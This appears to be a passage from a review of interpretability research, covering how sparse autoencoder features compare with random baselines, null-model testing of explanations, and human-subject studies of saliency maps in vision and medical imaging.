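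They also ran a control that should score poorly. They gave the trained model fresh noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared, so the model received no usable text.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the description. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well in many settings.

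The features of trained and random models did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was mostly lower and did not show this rise. High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction, because the control had high entropy throughout. But a feature that is active on many different tokens and still has an accurate description is unlikely to be just a token detector.

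A random network can yield describable features because it passes on structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few features are active, although their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "nature" even in a network that has learned nothing about nature. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks can also make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

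Other comparisons found higher interpretability scores for trained models. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In Heap and colleagues' own results, the random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low. Autoencoder size may be part of the reason. Each autoencoder had 64 features per activation dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoders have room for a separate feature for every token.

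Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess. A rare word such as "serendipitous" has a meaning of its own, so a feature that merely detects it looks meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. This seems right, but it also suggests that the failure comes from scores that reward features that merely detect tokens.

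Several people made that objection in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One pointed out that "active on this token" is the easiest description to write and to check, and that the sampled features of random models were all of this kind. Another quoted the 2023 study of one-layer models, in which a random network had many single-token features and the rest made little sense. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that they learn nothing from them.

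### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized the autoencoder instead. Before that, they tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each sample was the sum of about 20 of them. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct number of features and level of sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

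When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

The count of recovered features weights them all equally, although the most common was active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features supply about 55 per cent of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the data without finding the others. But rarity can't explain the poor recovery in the test where all features were equally common. There, BatchTopK explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9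 per cent of them, which shows that the task was possible.

For real activations, they used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
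- A frozen encoder has random weights, so training can change only the threshold at which a feature becomes active, and the decoder.

The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to sort 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 that don't. The probing score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that recognises a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most useful feature. The editing test replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

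In the headline comparison, which used one layer of Gemma, the best restricted version on each measure scored 0.87 against the unrestricted version's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single restricted version produced all three scores. The averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design were as follows.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
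|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in probing. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder therefore hardly edits at all. For the other Gemma layer and for Llama, every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing, so the trained and restricted versions match there because none of them works.

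The trained autoencoders also did better more often than the headline result suggests. Across both models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and restricted versions 30 times on each measure. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 on probing and 20 on editing.

Small gaps in these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For single-feature probing, two single evaluations had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable, so the headline gap of 0.03 could be noise. With five features per concept, the threshold was 0.012. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap in that setting, with 0.85 for the trained autoencoder and 0.80 for the best restricted one, so the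 difference is probably real, though modest.

### How random are the frozen features?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen direction can't represent a real feature except by luck. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation concerns directions that point exactly at the feature, but a direction can be useful without doing that. Write a soft-frozen direction at the edge of its permitted range as

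$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is its random start and $u$ is a direction of length 1 at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. If it chooses a real feature of the network, $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so the learned part is some 30 times what chance would provide.

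Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95. Scores fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64 in probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 in editing, and they take this as a sign that these scores don't depend on learned directions. But the learned part can still reach 0.31 under this limit, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

The encoder alone determines when a feature is active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that activity. Versions with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still have a fully trained encoder, so the version with a frozen encoder is the fairer random baseline for interpretability. It did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Even this baseline takes the activations of a trained language model as input, so a random feature can respond to something the model has learned.

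Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training, too, leaves directions close to their random starts. In one autoencoder, most of the improvement in reconstruction came in the first 5 per cent of training, when the directions had barely moved. If directions stayed that close, autoencoders with different starts should learn different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random seeds. On average, a feature from one run had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75 per cent of the other runs. If two directions had each gained only a component of length 0.6 along a shared feature, their similarity would be about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so most of these features must have moved much further from their starts, at least in GPT-2.

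### Do the features fail, or only the scores?

The scores also have faults. Chanin found that two standard measures that work by switching features off could get worse as an autoencoder trained, so an untrained one would score better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for an image model with an untrained one and with random activations. Two measures based on labelled concepts dropped clearly for the random versions, two others hardly changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Some scores can therefore detect learning that others miss. *SAE-Audit* (2026) also found that autoencoder features consistently outscored an equal number of random directions in a system for predicting properties of clinical trials.

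Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves. The learned features fail on their artificial data, but it is uncertain how far this applies to language models. They conclude that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to real activations, because its restricted versions also score nearly as well as the trained one. This conclusion doesn't follow if, as they argue, the scores don't show whether an autoencoder has found the true features.

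Checking whether features recur across random seeds is a more direct test, but the results vary widely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found counterparts for 92 per cent of features in autoencoders with 512 features and for 55 per cent in those with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched fewer than 4 per cent. Too little training might explain some of the low figures. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when computing power was limited, reconstruction could look finished even though the similarity between two runs was within 1.5 per cent of the similarity between random dictionaries.

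Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that recurred across runs damaged reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many features that seldom recurred. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automated descriptions of features that seldom recurred, but in only 11 per cent of those for features that recurred in nearly every run. Recurring features therefore seem more likely to be ones the model uses and less likely to be detectors of word fragments. But recurrence alone can't show that training produced a feature, because a detector for a common word might recur even in a random network.

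Features that match in direction may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests that studies should also report how many matched pairs pass a test that compares these effects. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate and test it against a null model, such as the same network with random weights.

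The test runs the whole method on the trained network and on $B$ random ones. If $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ the score for random network $b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5 per cent. The paper applies the test to simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Classifiers trained to read positive or negative sentiment from BERT did better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers that read random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, the difference was significant only in the middle layers. Guessing is too easy a standard because a classifier can read much of this information directly from the words.

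The paper goes too far in claiming that no such false findings can remain when the null model has fully random weights. A test at the 5 per cent level still lets through up to 5 per cent of them, and more if someone tests many layers and reports the best result. The result also depends on the choice of null model. Heap and colleagues' re-randomised models, which kept the scale of the trained weights, resembled the trained models more closely than the models at initialisation did. *Null importance* (2026) makes the related point that feature-importance methods in general differ in how they define zero importance.

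Beating a random network also doesn't show that a set of features is the only good explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that seldom recur across runs still occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of features can describe the same region, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Someone who labels the features from one run may therefore have labelled only one of several equally good sets.

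## Studies with human users and in medicine

An explanation can describe a network accurately and still not help the person reading it. To test whether it helps, researchers give people a task, show the explanation to only some of them and compare the results. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, lists three common tasks: choosing the better of two models, predicting what a model will do with new data, and spotting an example that doesn't belong with the others.

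An explanation that doesn't help people may be wrong about the model, or it may be right but people misread it or cannot use it. The survey gives a reason to expect some conflict between accuracy and ease of use, since people want an explanation to select one or two causes, and a selective explanation cannot reflect the model perfectly. An explanation can also help people without being right about the model, because any heat map might make them look more carefully at a picture. The strongest studies therefore include a group whose heat map has nothing to do with the model.

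### Predicting a model's answers

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?". They paid 280 online workers to predict either whether the network would answer correctly or the exact answer it would give. Each worker saw one question with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers learned after each practice image what the network had done. Some also saw an explanation, which was a chart of the network's confidence, a map of where its attention mechanism focused, or a GradCAM map.

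Workers without feedback correctly predicted the network's success or failure 63 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always guessing success. Feedback raised this to about 76 per cent, and raised accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21 to 51 per cent. Workers noticed, for example, that the network tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

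The GradCAM maps did contain information about failures. A small network predicted failures with 73 per cent accuracy from the question and the map, but with only 65 per cent accuracy from the question and image features. Workers without feedback had plenty of room to improve, yet the maps didn't help them, which suggests that they couldn't read this information from a map. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because the network had learned from many labelled examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that when they tried the task themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

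A later study found a small benefit. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a version of VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps of those 12 images, but nobody saw a map of the photograph itself. Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without ($p = 0.045$), a difference of less than one photograph in 14.

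Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Those shown maps were right on only 44 per cent of the images where the network missed the animal and 49 per cent of those where it reported one that wasn't there. The published averages for all participants imply that the group without maps did worse, at about 30 and 45 per cent. The two groups were about equal on images that the network got right, so nearly all of the gain from maps seems to have come from the mistakes, where an explanation is most valuable. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study for this breakdown.

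The maps also led participants to focus on things that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants with maps named such features in 84 per cent of their answers, compared with 55 per cent for those without maps. They mentioned the background and colour less often. This is a risk if the network depends on contrast or lighting, which no group of pixels can represent.

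### Three tasks with different results

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, made the most careful comparison of attribution methods. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Participants saw the explanations only while studying, so they couldn't infer the prediction directly from the map. The control group saw maps of the parts of an image that stand out to the eye, made without using the network.

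In the first task, a network distinguished wolves from huskies partly by the background. The second used photographs of leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used images of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tasks.

| Explanation | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
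|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped participants significantly more than no explanation did when the images showed wolves and huskies. For leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so. No method helped with the foxes. The gains are real successes because participants had to apply what they had learned to new images, and unrelated maps gave no comparable gain. Colin and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because participants who saw unrelated maps did slightly better on the leaves than those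 who saw no explanation.

They measure usefulness as accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without, which gives 1.34 for GradCAM on wolves and huskies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* subtracts the two accuracies instead. The choice matters when comparing tasks, because the ratio has a lower maximum when people already do well without explanations. The maximum is 1.33 on the leaves and 1.62 on the wolves and huskies.

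The study also tested whether more faithful methods are more useful. It measured faithfulness with a deletion test, and the scores did not predict which methods helped people. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. This suggests that deletion scores are a poor guide to choosing useful methods, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness itself, since Tomsett and colleagues had found that such scores can be unreliable.

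Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not which features it detects there. Someone who learns that the classifier uses a wolf's surroundings can look for snow in the next picture, but if they learn that it uses a fox's ears, they still don't know whether it responds to the ears' shape, size or colour. If this explanation is right, even a perfectly faithful map would have failed on the foxes. In support of it, they found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task, where maps were least useful. But the study had only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

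### Accepting or rejecting an answer

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to trust a particular answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave this task to 320 people without special expertise. Each person saw photographs with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and accepted or rejected each label. Some groups saw only this, while others also saw either a heat map or the three most similar training images with the same label. One type of heat map came from a separate network that marks whatever object stands out, so it contained no information about the classifier's reasons.

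For the main comparison, the researchers used equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The participants' average accuracies were as follows.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
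| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small region that most strongly supports the label. On ImageNet, the heat maps did not differ significantly from one another. On the dog images, both Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people perform significantly worse.

The figures for dogs look poor partly because about two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right that often. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made people more willing to accept a label, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong. They therefore also calculated results for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the original datasets. On this measure, people shown similar images did best on the dogs, with 82.9 per cent accuracy.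 The classifier alone, using a confidence threshold, reached 81.1 per cent, and people shown only its confidence or a heat map were less accurate than the classifier alone.

On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the classifier alone reached 80.8 per cent accuracy, people who saw its confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8 per cent. A heat map that did not depend on the classifier helped about as much, possibly by pointing out the object, so the improvement is not evidence that people understood the classifier any better.

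Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five who saw GradCAM maps averaged 68.0 per cent. The groups were small and scores varied widely among the GradCAM users, so the gap could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that expertise makes heat maps more useful.

Results for text have been more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attributions helped people sort books into categories, judge the sentiment of film reviews and detect fake reviews. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a trivia game in which highlighting the words that a question shared with a proposed answer helped people decide faster whether to trust the answer. Attribution may work better for words than for pixels, because readers can see from a highlighted word what the model used as well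 as where it is.

Some of these gains may come from people trusting the model more rather than understanding it better. Nguyen and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues traced an improvement to people accepting more of the model's answers, right or wrong. Lai and Tan found that highlighting words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. Many of the text classifiers in this early work were also much simpler than the image networks of the time, let alone today's language models.

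### Recognising what activates a unit

In studies of units, participants usually predict which of two images activates a unit more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this task with channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images, either photographs or feature visualisations, that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated it more.

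In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with feature visualisations. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again worked better, and experts did no better than lay participants. Showing only one strongly activating image reduced accuracy to 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for visualisations. Feature visualisations therefore convey something about ordinary units, although Geirhos and colleagues later showed that developers can manipulate them. Photographs convey more, and anyone with a dataset can find suitable ones.

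*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to test whether larger networks have clearer units. A larger network could give each feature its own unit instead of storing features in superposition. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units from nine image models, the largest with 89 million parameters and some trained on 400 million images. With photographs, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, from 2014.

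Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activity. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualisations. Huang and colleagues similarly found that descriptions based on a neuron's top examples often fail on other inputs.

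Participants can also score above chance on this task without seeing what strongly activates a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, an image transformer. They could still see the images that activated the unit least, and could rule out whichever new photograph resembled them.

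In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 had scored 80. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer comes out ahead, by about 26 points to 23, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But a model with a higher baseline also has less room above it. The standard correction for guessing divides the gain by that room:

$$\frac{83 - 60}{100 - 60} \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} \approx 0.57$$

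The two models are equal on this measure. The control still shows that raw scores are a poor way to rank models that differ by a few points.

Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image transformers and showed people the images that most activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a feature visualisation. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where chance is 50, the median clicking score was 86 for ViT-B, which was trained on labelled images. Four foundation models, trained on far broader data without class labels, scored between 71 and 80.

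People's feeling of understanding was a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, yet that model had the lowest clicking score.

Features active in a small area were easier to understand, and models with more such features scored higher. Part of this relationship may come from the method, because the same type of heat map measured how concentrated a feature was and determined whether a click was correct. These heat maps are themselves attributions, so a participant could understand a feature and still lose points because the map was wrong. Scoring the clicks with a different attribution method did not change the broad ranking, which makes large errors of this kind less likely.

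The paper also claims that there is no trade-off between interpretability and capability, because the two did not correlate significantly. Six models are too few to support this claim. The correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, which is compatible with a substantial trade-off.

### Medical images and clinical decisions

In medicine, researchers often check a heat map against a doctor's outline of the diseased area. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022 and found that the maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. That matters to anyone using a map to find a tumour or a collapsed lung, but overlap with a doctor's outline measures whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful. If a classifier recognises collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would mark the tube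 and score poorly.

How well a heat map overlaps the object in an image doesn't reliably indicate whether the map will help people. Nguyen and colleagues measured the overlap between their heat maps and boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ordinary photographs. The correlation between this overlap and participants' accuracy was 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for GradCAM on dog images and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets.

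Tests on the model itself can fill part of the gap. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested attribution maps of medical images for localisation, repeatability across separately trained models, and sensitivity to randomised weights. No method passed every test.

Evidence on whether explanations improve medical decisions is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which attributions helped people predict the risk of hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) from tables of patient data. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bussone and colleagues in which primary care physicians used a system to diagnose balance disorders. Those who received a fuller explanation relied on the system too much, accepting its suggestions even though they knew it could be wrong.

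In a randomised study in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a model's errors. The clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases that included chest X-rays, sometimes with the help of a deliberately biased model. Showing them heat maps of what the biased model had used did not protect them from its errors.

If the maps in that experiment were faithful, the clinicians either missed the bias or didn't know what to do about it. If not, even a perfect reader could not have used the maps to find it. A better attribution method would fix only unfaithful maps, while training clinicians to read maps would help only if the maps were faithful. To find out which problem they face, researchers could plant a cue that the model must use, confirm that the map marks it, and ask clinicians what the model relied on before asking for a diagnosis. Adebayo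 and colleagues had planted faults in their user tests, where people mostly judged a model by its predictions, not its maps. Clinicians who do the same have little protection when a biased model gives a believable diagnosis.
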